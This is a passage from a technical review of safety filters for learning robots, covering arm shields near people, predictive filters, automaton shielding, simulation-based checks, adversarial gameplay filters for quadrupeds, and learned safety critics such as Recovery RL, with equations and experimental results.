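They assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an industrial safety standard, and that sensors measure the joints within a known error. Let $\mathcal{H}(t)$ be the space the person could occupy at time $t$, and $\mathcal{R}(t)$ the space the arm could occupy. A movement passes if

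$$\mathcal{R}(t) \cap \mathcal{H}(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } t \text{ until the arm has stopped.}$$

The software represents limbs and robot links as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap only if the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii, so the test is very fast.

The shield always tests one short step of the intended path followed by a braking manoeuvre. If this movement passes, the arm executes the step; otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a verified way to stop. The policy picks a new joint target every 200 milliseconds, but the shield repeats its check every 4 milliseconds, so the arm can react to the person in the middle of an action and resume the action once the way is clear. A check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

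Under the worst-case assumption, the arm must start braking far from the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example were a hand that could move at 2 m/s. The arm takes 0.35 s to stop from 0.7 m/s. In that time the hand could travel 0.7 m and the arm would travel 0.12 m, so the arm would have to start braking when they were 0.82 m apart. Thumm and Althoff reduce this distance by letting the arm's joints brake at up to 10 rad/s² in an emergency, compared with a maximum acceleration of 2 rad/s² in normal operation.

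A stopped arm counts as safe even if the person then walks into it. This standard is weaker than Fraichard's criteria, which would require the arm to move out of the way. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often relax the definition of safety in this way, so that a robot still counts as safe when someone else makes a collision inevitable.

In simulation, Thumm and Althoff first gave the arm random target positions. About 20% of runs without the shield ended in a dangerous collision, compared with none of the runs with it. Both versions reached the target in about 65% of runs. Of all runs with the shield, about 10% ended when the simulated person touched the stopped arm and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

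In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The unshielded arm collided in almost every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs after that, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. Because a collision ends the run, preventing collisions gave the policy more chance to discover the longer route.

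The simulated person always followed the same motion-capture recording, with small changes in position and timing, so these results are weak evidence of how often the shield would interrupt work beside people who move differently. The proof covers any movement within the speed limit, but it assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff point to an existing method that allows for deviations.

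### Planning a way back to safety

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a complete plan that begins with the proposed action and ends somewhere safe. In Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter solves the following problem at every time step:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \big\|a^{\text{task}} - a_0\big\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i,a_i),\;\; s_i \in \mathcal{X},\;\; a_i \in \mathcal{U},\;\; s_N \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}.$$

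A plan of $N$ steps is valid if every state respects the limits $\mathcal{X}$, every action respects the limits $\mathcal{U}$, and the last state lies in a *terminal set* $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$, where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The task policy's action passes if a valid plan can start with it. Otherwise, the robot executes the closest action that can start a valid plan.

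For the arm, the terminal set could be any state in which the arm is at rest short of the obstacle. After a step of full acceleration, no plan can stop the arm in time, so the filter flags the action. Too short a horizon makes this filter overcautious. Full braking from 0.7 m/s takes 0.35 s, so a plan with 0.1 s steps needs at least four steps. With a three-step horizon, the filter would find no valid plan even though the arm can stop safely.

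If the filter fails to find a full-length plan at some later step, the robot still has the rest of its previous plan, which leads to the terminal set in $N-1$ steps. It can follow that plan to the end and then switch to the terminal controller. So if the model is perfect and a valid plan exists at the start, the robot stays safe indefinitely.

With an imperfect model, the robot drifts away from its plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger compensate by tightening the limits along the plan. They write each limit on the state as a function that must not exceed 1, and at step $i$ they replace the 1 with $1-\epsilon_i$, where

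$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

$\epsilon$ sets the size of the allowance, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback control can correct a deviation. A robot that corrects deviations slowly has a $\rho$ close to 1 and needs more room.

One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5° past vertical. The terminal set was a range of slow movements around the hanging position. After eight practice runs, about 30 seconds in total, the pendulum reached the top and had not broken any limits. The same learning method broke limits when used without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

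With the settings $\epsilon$ = 0.02 and $\rho$ = 0.99, the formula's allowance for model error makes the limits 38% tighter by the end of a 20-step plan, and by step 58 it would leave no permitted states. A longer plan gives the robot more time to reach safety, but the prediction becomes less reliable with each step.

The proof shows that for every choice of $\epsilon$ the filter can tolerate a small enough model error, but it doesn't give the size of that error. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the pendulum's settings by running simulations with randomly sampled models, so in practice the guarantee depended partly on those simulations.

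### Checking a finite list of actions

If a machine chooses from a short list of actions, a computer can work through every possible course of events in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses the safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. Software translates them into an *automaton*, a network of states and transitions in which every violation leads to an error state. A second automaton is a simplified model of how the surroundings can behave. The software combines the two into a game and finds all the states from which the machine can avoid the error state, whatever the surroundings do.

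One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres.

The policy can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield chooses a safe action from outside the list. The guarantee holds only if the second automaton includes everything the surroundings might do, so it no longer applies if more water flows in than the automaton allows for. To use this method on an arm with continuously variable joint speeds, someone would first have to divide the arm's movements into a finite number of choices.

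### What happens when the model is wrong

All these guarantees no longer hold when the model's assumptions are wrong, for example when someone throwing an object moves a hand faster than 2 m/s. An engineer can choose wider bounds, but this shrinks the safe set and may leave it empty. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that strict guarantees require a model that covers the real behaviour. They consider probabilistic methods more suitable for errors without a known limit.

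Gaussian processes let the engineer derive the error bound from data, but they make the guarantee probabilistic. They describe the error at each state by a normal distribution, which has no outer limit, so any finite interval leaves some probability that the true error lies outside it. The result also depends on prior assumptions about the error, such as how smoothly it varies between states.

An error interval can be less reliable over a whole run than at a single state. If an interval contained the error with 95% probability at each of 100 independent states, it would contain all 100 errors with a probability of only 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring states are similar, so the real figure would be much higher, though usually still below 95%. Cheng and colleagues apply the same percentage to a single interval and to staying in the safe set permanently. The second claim holds only if the intervals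 are right at all the relevant states together. Wabersich and Zeilinger explicitly require their error bound to hold at all times with the stated probability.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound only has to hold at every state along one contour of equal $V$ between the robot and the edge of the safe set, because the backup policy can then stop the robot from crossing that contour. But a contour contains infinitely many states, and the numerical methods they found could handle only about 25 at once. In flight, the system therefore estimated the probability that the bound was right at just the current state, and the backup policy took over if this probability fell too low. This check ensures only that $V$ is unlikely to fall at that moment.

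In one of two further flights that tested the check, the system recalculated the disturbance bound and the safe set from its own data, which took about two seconds. The first update used only 10 seconds of flight and produced a safe set that was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the backup policy kept it away from the ground. A second update, from 20 seconds of data, corrected the mistake.

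In the other flight, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground without the check, even though the safety filter was running with a ±2 m/s² bound that had been ample before. With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can also make predictive filters fail. They add a second planning problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. They demonstrate this recovery in numerical examples.

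### How the cost grows with the number of variables

Grid-based reachability quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 values per variable, the quadrotor's two variables give 10,000 grid points, while a six-joint arm's twelve variables (six positions and six speeds) would give 10²⁴. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that both reachability and Gaussian processes scale poorly with the number of dimensions. They kept their own problem small by having a separate controller hold the quadrotor level, so the analysis only had to cover vertical flight. They also pointed to methods that divide a loosely connected system into smaller parts, and to special cases with exact solutions.

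Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Cheng and colleagues used only the latest 1,000 or so.

The other tests avoid the grid. A CBF condition takes little computation to check once someone has found a valid $h$, and the filters of Thumm and Althoff and of Wabersich and Zeilinger check only the movement the robot is about to make. This is how the arm's shield could handle six joints in half a millisecond. But these filters may reject an action that the largest safe set would allow, because the one braking path they check is blocked or the planned route is too short. The pendulum experiment had only two state variables, so it doesn't show how quickly a predictive filter could plan for a whole arm.

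Researchers were still working on these limits in 2026. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the conflict between proving safety and scaling up, and *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) concerns predictive filters whose dynamics model is a neural network. Another approach is to train a network to approximate $V$, sometimes from a compressed representation of camera images. This removes the need for a grid, but the original proof doesn't cover the network's errors.

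## Can a simulation test an action before the robot takes it?

A proof of safety needs equations that someone can analyse, but a simulated test only needs a physics simulator that can run forwards, calculating from moment to moment how bodies move and touch. Engineers can therefore use off-the-shelf software for robots with many joints, for which grid-based reachability is infeasible. However, each simulation follows only one course of events, while reachability covers every possible one within a set bound.

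Kiemel and colleagues tested this approach on a robot arm among moving obstacles and compared it with braking, a learned estimate of risk, and the distance rule from OptLayer.

### Simulating the action and an escape

At each decision, the system copies the current state into a background simulator. The simulator runs the proposed action for one time step, then lets the backup policy control the simulated robot for another $N$ steps. If nothing collides during these $N+1$ steps, the real robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action.

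In the braking example, the acceleration towards the obstacle would pass a simulation with $N=0$, because the arm is still 0.06 m away after 0.1 s. With $N=1$ and braking as the backup, the simulation also covers the next 0.1 s. At 0.9 m/s, the arm travels 0.08 m in that time even under full braking, so the simulation shows a collision and the real arm brakes instead.

Like the fallback in other safety filters, the backup action needs no new check, because the last approved simulation already included it. This works only if the backup policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

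The approved escape also covers only the $N$ simulated steps, and each backup step uses one of them. A new proposal therefore has to pass the test at least once every $N+1$ steps, unless the escape ends in a safe goal state.

Kiemel and colleagues identify three ways in which a collision can still happen:

- The robot starts in a state from which the backup policy cannot escape. Simulating the backup policy alone before the start can reveal this.
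- The horizon is too short. With $N=2$, the arm may have an approved escape from a ball for two steps and be hit on the third.
- The surroundings are random. If the simulated next ball comes from the left and the real one from the right, the simulation has checked the wrong future.

### How far ahead does the simulation have to look?

The test robot was a simulated KUKA iiwa, an industrial arm with seven joints, mounted on a table. It took an action every 0.1 s. Each action set the joints' accelerations in a range that kept them within their limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, so the motors could follow both the task policy and the backup policy.

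Kiemel and colleagues built three environments. In Space, a model space station and an asteroid circle the arm on fixed orbits. In Ball, a ball flies at the arm from a random direction, and as soon as it misses, another follows. In Human, a simulated person reaches for random points and ignores the arm.

They trained a backup policy for each environment by trial and error, with rewards for keeping away from the obstacles, the table and the arm's own links. Training runs started at random positions, speeds and accelerations, and lasted up to 2 s. The share of runs without a collision rose from 38–51% to 91–94%. It could not reach 100% because a collision was unavoidable from some starting states.

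The task policy in the first experiments chose random actions, much like an untrained network. Without any protection, the arm collided after about 3 s on average, mostly with itself or the table. For the tests with background simulation, Kiemel and colleagues chose starting states from which the backup policy could avoid collisions for at least 3 s. They also repeated the Ball and Human tests with predictable obstacles. The average times until a collision were:

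| Environment | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 2.7 s | 6.8 s | 170 s | over 2,000 s | over 2,000 s |
| Ball, random | 3.6 s | 10.4 s | 64 s | 160 s | 116 s |
| Ball, predictable | 3.8 s | 10.9 s | 69 s | 165 s | 182 s |
| Human, random | 3.7 s | 11.1 s | 63 s | 72 s | 65 s |
| Human, predictable | 3.7 s | 11.3 s | 701 s | over 2,000 s | over 2,000 s |

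Checking only the next step barely helped. A half-second escape was enough to prevent almost all of the arm's collisions with the table and with itself, but avoiding moving obstacles took longer. In Space, the system changed 4.3% of the actions with $N=0$, and the arm still collided within 3 s. With $N=20$, it changed 7.5% of the actions, which is not many more.

In Human, not knowing where the person will reach accounts for the whole difference between about a minute and more than half an hour. In Ball, predictability made almost no difference at $N=20$. Most of the remaining collisions there probably come from the finite horizon, since another ball is always coming.

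With random balls, a longer horizon even shortened the average time until a collision, from 160 s to 116 s. Kiemel and colleagues explain that when the future is unpredictable, a single simulation becomes less informative the further ahead it runs. The averages have no error margins, so part of this drop may be due to chance.

In Ball, the backup policy on its own lasted only 85 s, less than random actions with a background simulation, even though random actions contribute nothing to safety by themselves. This is probably because the system tests a new proposal at every step, which gives it many chances to find a better way out than the backup policy's own. In Human, the backup policy alone outlasted random actions with the simulation. It ran for more than 40,000 s because it could move the arm away from the person and keep it there, whereas random actions kept bringing the arm back.

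The simulations were too slow for a real robot. At $N=20$, computing a movement took between 2.3 and 5.2 times as long as the movement itself. In Space, the system had 0.1 s to make each decision, but simulating the required 2.1 s of motion took about 0.24 s on a desktop processor. Even at $N=5$, the computation was slightly too slow in Space and Ball and took at least twice the available time in Human.

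### Braking instead of evading

Braking as the backup policy takes much less computation than using a trained one, because it needs no training and ends quickly. The arm took an average of 2.9 time steps to stop. With braking as the backup, it collided after 13.9 s in Space, 21.3 s in Ball and 31.9 s in Human, each time with a moving obstacle. With the trained backup policy at $N=5$, the arm went between two and twelve times as long before colliding.

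Because a braking arm cannot dodge, braking also required more adjustments, for example 9.7% of actions in Space compared with 7.5%.

Braking works very well when nothing else moves. In his dissertation, Kiemel tested it in simulation on up to three arms sharing a table and on the upper body of the humanoid robot ARMAR-6. In 900 runs of 8 s for each set-up, no robot collided with itself, another robot or a fixed obstacle. Without the check, a humanoid taking random actions collided in 75% of runs.

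The simulator counted any approach closer than 1 cm as a collision, to allow for small differences between the planned and actual positions. This margin was needed, since the humanoid once came within 0.21 cm of a collision. The simulation can also check other limits. When Kiemel reduced the permitted motor torques by 40%, a single arm exceeded them in 52% of runs if the simulation checked only for collisions, and in none if it also checked torque.

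The short horizon made real-time use possible. With collision checking, computing took at most 12% of the movement's duration for one arm and 30% for the humanoid. Kiemel also ran the method on a real arm and turned a monitor in front of it to a position that the task policy had not encountered in training. The policy still steered towards its target, now behind the monitor, and the arm braked in time. The simulator had the monitor's new position, so this test shows that the check can handle a changed obstacle if the simulator's model is updated.

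### Replacing the simulation with a network

For moving obstacles, Kiemel and colleagues moved the slow part of the work to before deployment. They simulated many random states, each followed by one random action and 20 steps of the backup policy, and recorded $c=1$ if a collision occurred and $c=0$ if not. They then trained a *risk network* to output an estimate $\hat c$ that minimises the average of

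$$-\big[c\,\log \hat c + (1-c)\,\log(1-\hat c)\big].$$

If 30 out of 100 similar cases end in a collision, the network's average loss is lowest when it outputs 0.3. The network can therefore learn the probability of a collision even though each simulation only shows whether one happened. This suits surroundings that change randomly, because the estimate draws on many possible futures instead of one.

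They compared four ways of using such a network:

- The network receives the current state and the proposed action.
- It receives only the current state. This tends to flag danger too late, when the robot is already in a risky state.
- It receives the next state, with the arm's movement calculated from the proposed action and the obstacles treated as if they stood still.
- It receives the next state, with the obstacles' movement forecast as well.

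At any given adjustment rate, the version with a full forecast kept the arm free of collisions longest in all three environments. But Kiemel and colleagues assumed that the obstacles' next state could be forecast, which is easy for a ball in flight and harder for a person. The first version needs no forecast, so it is easier to use on a real robot.

Kiemel and colleagues tested how the risk threshold affects a useful task by training robot arms to reach as many target points as possible. They set the threshold so that the system changed a chosen share of actions at the start of training. The table gives the results after training, with the state-and-action network first and the full forecast second.

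| Environment | Share changed at start | Targets per second | Time until collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 14.0% | 1.01 / 0.94 | 423 s / 887 s |
| Space | 16.5% | 0.93 / 0.90 | 428 s / 1,647 s |
| Ball | 15.0% | 0.70 / 0.71 | 69 s / 69 s |
| Ball | 30.0% | 0.52 / 0.51 | 89 s / 83 s |
| Human | 6.5% | 0.79 / 0.70 | 96 s / 114 s |
| Human | 7.5% | 0.49 / 0.63 | 191 s / 139 s |

A stricter threshold generally meant fewer collisions and fewer targets reached. In Ball, doubling the initial adjustment rate reduced the number of targets reached by about a quarter and delayed the average collision by only 14 to 20 s.

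The networks took between 9% and 19% of the movement's duration to compute, regardless of how far ahead the training simulations ran, but they can make mistakes that a simulation would not. Kiemel and colleagues conclude that background simulation works best where everything moves predictably.

They also compared the state-and-action network with OptLayer's distance rule. To keep the number of limits low, they removed the table from Space, ignored self-collisions and represented the obstacles and the end of the arm as spheres. When actions were random, the distance rule changed 12.3% of them and the arm collided after 36 s, while the network changed 7.1% and the arm collided after 855 s. After training, the arm reached 0.82 targets per second with the network and 0.70 with the distance rule, and it collided about half as often with the network.

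The distance rule may do worse partly because its limits conflict with each other. But its performance also depends heavily on its settings, so one comparison in a simplified environment isn't enough to show how much better the network is.

The backup policy and the risk network don't depend on the task, so Kiemel and colleagues could reuse both for a second task, in which the arm dropped balls into moving basketball hoops. In Space and Human, the trained arm averaged more than 20,000 s without a collision while scoring more than once a second. In Ball, it lasted 86 s, about as long as the backup policy by itself.

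In a test on a real KUKA iiwa, the networks were fast enough and the arm could follow the movements. The test used the Space environment, and Kiemel and colleagues assumed that the space station and asteroid moved as in training. It therefore gives little evidence about obstacles that a robot has to detect with sensors. Kiemel and colleagues list the effect of measurement errors as a question for future work.

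### Simulating against an adversary

A risk network averages over possible futures, so it may accept an action that fails only in rare ones. The alternative is to simulate the worst future. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to find that future.

The four-legged robots had 36 state variables, far more than the five or six that grid-based reachability can handle. In simulation, one network learned to keep the robot from falling while another, the *adversary*, learned to knock it over. The adversary could push any point of the robot's body in any direction with up to 50 N. A third network learned to predict the outcome.

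When the robot runs, the filter simulates one match. The robot takes the action proposed by the task policy and then follows the backup policy, while the adversary attacks throughout. The filter approves the action if the simulated robot reaches a stable, low stance within the horizon $H$ without falling first. With $\hat s_k$ for the simulated state after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{T}$ for the stable stances and $\mathcal{F}$ for falls, the condition is

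$$\hat s_\tau \in \mathcal{T} \text{ for some } \tau \le H, \quad\text{and}\quad \hat s_k \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } k \le \tau.$$

The stable stance serves the same purpose as the terminal set in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, so a horizon that is too short makes the gameplay filter overcautious but not unsafe. In simulation, the gameplay filter kept every run safe even with a horizon of ten steps, although it intervened more often. At short horizons, a filter that required only that the robot not fall within the horizon led to more falls than using no filter.

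The robot also has to be able to maintain the stable stance. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) shows this with a quadruped jumping a 25 cm gap. A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side safely often got it across, but left it vulnerable to falling on landing or just afterwards. A filter that also required the robot to stay safe afterwards succeeded significantly more often.

Like Kiemel, Nguyen and colleagues used the PyBullet simulator. They simulated 3 s per match on one core of a laptop processor and repeated the check about 3.5 times a second. Each match took less than 0.3 s, and most of that delay came from the wireless connection to the robot. The simulation kept up with the robot partly because the filter made fewer decisions per second than Kiemel's arm.

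The filter was tested on a Spirit S40 robot while people pulled the robot with a rope, and separately on uneven ground, which the training had not included. One baseline was a *critic filter*, which skips the match and relies on the third network's prediction.

| S40 robot | Runs without a fall, pulling | Pulls withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground | Time to goal, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
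| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |
| Critic filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |

Several of the pulls exceeded 50 N. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people cannot repeat pulls exactly, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. On uneven ground, the filter made the robot safer but slower, with successful runs taking about two and a half times as long as without a filter.

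On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, a simple walking policy with the filter avoided falling in 8 of 10 runs. The same kind of policy without the filter fell every time, and the manufacturer's walking controller avoided falling in 7 of 10 runs. The filter made a weak controller about as robust as a commercial one, but ten runs are too few to show that the filtered policy was better.

Training the backup controller against an adversary probably made it better at withstanding force than training it with random pushes would have. It withstood at least 100 N in each of four pulling tests, while a controller trained with random forces withstood as little as 43 N. In operation, the filter switches from the backup controller to a simpler standing controller once the robot is stable, and the two together withstood only 59 N in the worst case.

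A match is informative only if the adversary attacks well. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training a new adversary against the finished filter. The robot avoided falling in only 3% of 1,000 simulated runs, compared with 84% to 89% under random forces. They see this partly as a sign of the filter's strength, because the new adversary has to learn better attacks to beat a robust opponent. Those attacks also defeated the other controllers. But the result also shows that the filter's own adversary had missed many ways to make the robot fall, even within the 50 N limit.

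Nguyen and colleagues argue that a fall in a simulated match shows a real danger, because the filter has found a disturbance within the limit that makes the robot fall. This assumes the simulator is accurate, and a better backup policy might still have saved the robot. If the simulated robot survives, the adversary may have missed a disturbance that would make the robot fall. The researchers conclude that the method should not be the only safeguard in a system where failure would be unacceptable.

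Instead of simulating one match, an earlier method from the same group, ISAACS, computed a region containing every path the robot could take under the disturbance. According to the *ISAACS poster*, this stricter check had no violations, while simulated matches rarely failed. But Nguyen and colleagues report that the stricter check intervened five times as often as a filter based on grid reachability.

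Other papers address how the adversary is trained. *MAGICS* (2024) introduced an algorithm proven to converge to a local equilibrium between the two opponents. In tests on a quadruped, its controllers withstood pulling better than those from the earlier method. Because the equilibrium is only local, a stronger attack may still exist. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this algorithm to train filters for robots that compete with each other, including in a game with 62 observed quantities. The adversary represents the opposing robot, and the filter simulates that robot's worst-case action at run time.

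### Running many simulations at once

With enough computing power, a filter could simulate many futures in parallel instead of relying on one adversary. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes a filter for a robot that handles objects in surroundings whose properties it doesn't know exactly. The filter simulates the whole planned movement with different values for these properties. It can then recheck a small selection of the simulated steps with many more values, which takes far less computation than repeating the whole simulation.

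The paper estimates that if simulations ran ten times faster than real time on each of 100 parallel threads, a computer could complete 1,000 full simulations in the time the movement takes. If it rechecked only one step in a thousand, it could cover a million combinations in the same time. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume the filter can run for as long as the entire movement, so a 5 s movement could mean a 5 s wait.

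Even 1,000 simulations can't rule out a small risk. If they are random samples of what could happen and none ends in a collision, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A filter needs a reliable description of the possible disturbances to establish even this limit, because samples from the wrong range don't measure the real risk.

More threads also don't make a single simulation faster, because each step depends on the one before. In Space, one check at $N=20$ took 0.24 s, so even a hundred processors would have missed the 0.1 s deadline. They could have checked a hundred possible futures in those 0.24 s, which would help with random balls or an unpredictable person, but only if the robot made decisions less often or the simulator ran faster.

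Parallel simulations can also test several backup policies. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) proposes a collection of them, such as braking and evasive turns, and simulates each one separately, for example on a graphics processor. The filter selects one policy based on the current situation and solves a single optimisation problem to adjust the action. An arm could then brake near a fixed obstacle and dodge a moving one without an engineer choosing between the two in advance.

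*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) shows a weakness of testing alternatives separately, although its filter uses optimisation instead of simulation. The task policy offers several possible movements at once, for example towards different goals. In one simulated layout, a filter that corrected each alternative separately and picked the best result stopped the robot, whereas a filter that considered all of them in one optimisation problem reached a goal.

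## Can a robot learn from data which actions are risky?

A robot can learn from recorded examples which actions lead to trouble. This is useful for dangers such as liquid spilling from a cup, which is hard to describe with equations or to simulate but easy to see in a picture. Kiemel and colleagues also trained a network on data, but they generated the data in a simulator by running a backup policy after each action. Most other methods learn from steps the robot records while it works, so they need neither a simulator nor a finished backup policy.

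### Early measures of risk

In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki gave a definition of risk that is similar to those in much of the later work. As García and Fernández (2014) recount it in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, an *error state* is one in which a run ends with damage or injury. The risk of a state under a policy is the probability that a run starting there ends in an error state. Error states have risk 1, and states where a run ends normally have risk 0. The risk of any other state depends on what the policy does.

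In 2008, Hans and colleagues worked on safe exploration for a gas turbine, which is too expensive to break during learning. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022), Hans's team used human-designed criteria to separate safe from unsafe states, and counted a system as unsafe if it reached an unsafe state.

García and Fernández measured distance instead. Their system stores states $s_j$ from runs in which a safe but mediocre controller does the task. For a new state $s$, it looks up the nearest stored state and sets

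$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\theta$ a limit chosen in advance. The robot explores by adding small random changes to the controller's actions. When it reaches an unknown state, the original controller takes over and brings it back.

A big advantage of this measure is that it needs no examples of damage. But it treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous, so it also flags harmless new states. García and Fernández also assume that no known state is an error state. If $\theta$ is too large, a point just beyond a cliff edge could count as known because the robot once drove close to the edge.

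### Training a safety critic

A *safety critic* is a network that estimates the risk of an action in a given state. Its training data consist of single steps, each with a state, an action, the next state and a label $c$, which is 1 if the state violates a safety rule and 0 if it does not. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the quantity that the critic has to learn as

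$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

If the robot is already violating a rule, the value is 1 and the run ends. Otherwise, it is the expected value at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ of at most 1. For each recorded step, the algorithm adjusts the critic network to shrink the squared difference between its output and the value calculated this way. The estimated risk therefore rises first for the step just before a collision and then for earlier ones, even though nobody has labelled those steps as dangerous.

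With a discount factor of 1, $Q$ would be the probability of a violation, but a smaller factor gives less weight to distant violations. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ = 0.8, a collision that is certain to happen has a value of 0.8 one step ahead, 0.33 five steps ahead and 0.26 six steps ahead. Thananjeyan and colleagues combined this factor with a risk threshold of 0.3 in one of their tasks, so the check flags such a collision up to five steps ahead. The discount factor and the threshold together therefore act as a horizon, which is two to eight steps in their other tasks.

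The discount also makes the output ambiguous. A value of 0.3 could mean a 37.5% chance of a collision at the next step or a near-certain collision about five steps away. A larger discount factor gives earlier warning, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, high values spread across the workspace and the critic no longer clearly separated safe states from unsafe ones.

Violations are usually easy to label. In the simulated tasks with blocks, a violation occurred when any block tilted by at least 15 degrees. Labelling an action as safe is harder, because a violation might still occur after the recording ends. Zhang and Guo avoid this problem by training a classifier to distinguish steps in runs that ended in a violation from steps drawn at random from all runs. Bayes' theorem converts the classifier's output $F$ into a risk of $F/(1-F)$, so an output of one third means a risk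 of one half.

### Recovery RL

Recovery RL begins with a set of recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the tasks with blocks, they guided a gripper towards a red block and added random noise when it came close, which often toppled something. They trained the critic and the recovery policy on this data before the task policy took its first action.

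During learning, the system uses the switching rule, with the critic's output as the risk estimate and the recovery policy as the backup. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest risk according to the critic. The model-based version learns to predict the next state, then searches for a sequence of actions with low total risk. All the networks keep learning from new experience. They need to, because the critic estimates the risk under the current mix of task and recovery actions.

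The experiments covered six simulated tasks and one on a real surgical robot. Using only an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. In the two simplest navigation tasks, Recovery RL almost never violated a rule. The table covers the other five tasks. Its last column gives the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control, with the model-free version listed first.

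| Task | Recorded steps | Violating steps among them | Violations during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Lifting a block out of a cluster | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| The same with a moving arm nearby | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not run |

When violations occurred in the block-lifting task, the critic had nearly always flagged the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent them. On the surgical robot, the critic missed every danger that led to a violation. These two kinds of failure aren't fully separated, because a late warning from the critic counts as a failure of the recovery policy.

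Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes plus one by its violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and three times higher on the real robot. The competing methods put safety into the training objective, and most used the same critic and recorded data as Recovery RL, so the gain came largely from the separate recovery policy. However, methods with different numbers of violations can get the same score. A robot with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, and so does one with 999 successes and nine violations. The real-robot tests also had only three runs per method.

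Skipping the initial training on recorded violations made performance in the block-lifting task much worse, while stopping all later updates to the critic and recovery policy did much less harm. But 1,000 recorded steps worked about as well as 20,000. If the smaller set had the same share of violations as the larger one, it contained only about 18 violating steps.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

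A critic with little data makes errors in both directions, and these errors do not cancel out. The filter lets through actions with low estimates, so it tends to pass exactly those dangerous actions whose risk the critic has underestimated. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore trained a critic to overestimate. They added a term to the squared error that the training minimises:

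$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Minimising the first expectation lowers the estimated risk of actions in the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$. The second expectation is subtracted, which raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose in the same states. These effects roughly cancel when the policy repeats recorded actions, but the increase dominates when it chooses new ones. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the increase. Lowering the risk threshold would instead make the filter stricter everywhere.

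If the critic's estimate for an action exceeds a threshold, the system draws other actions from the policy until one passes. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate per run and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the latest batch of runs. If the robot has just failed more often than permitted, the threshold is negative, so no action with a positive estimate passes, and the robot takes the candidate with the lowest estimate.

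Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of failure after every update of the policy. The limit contains the term

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

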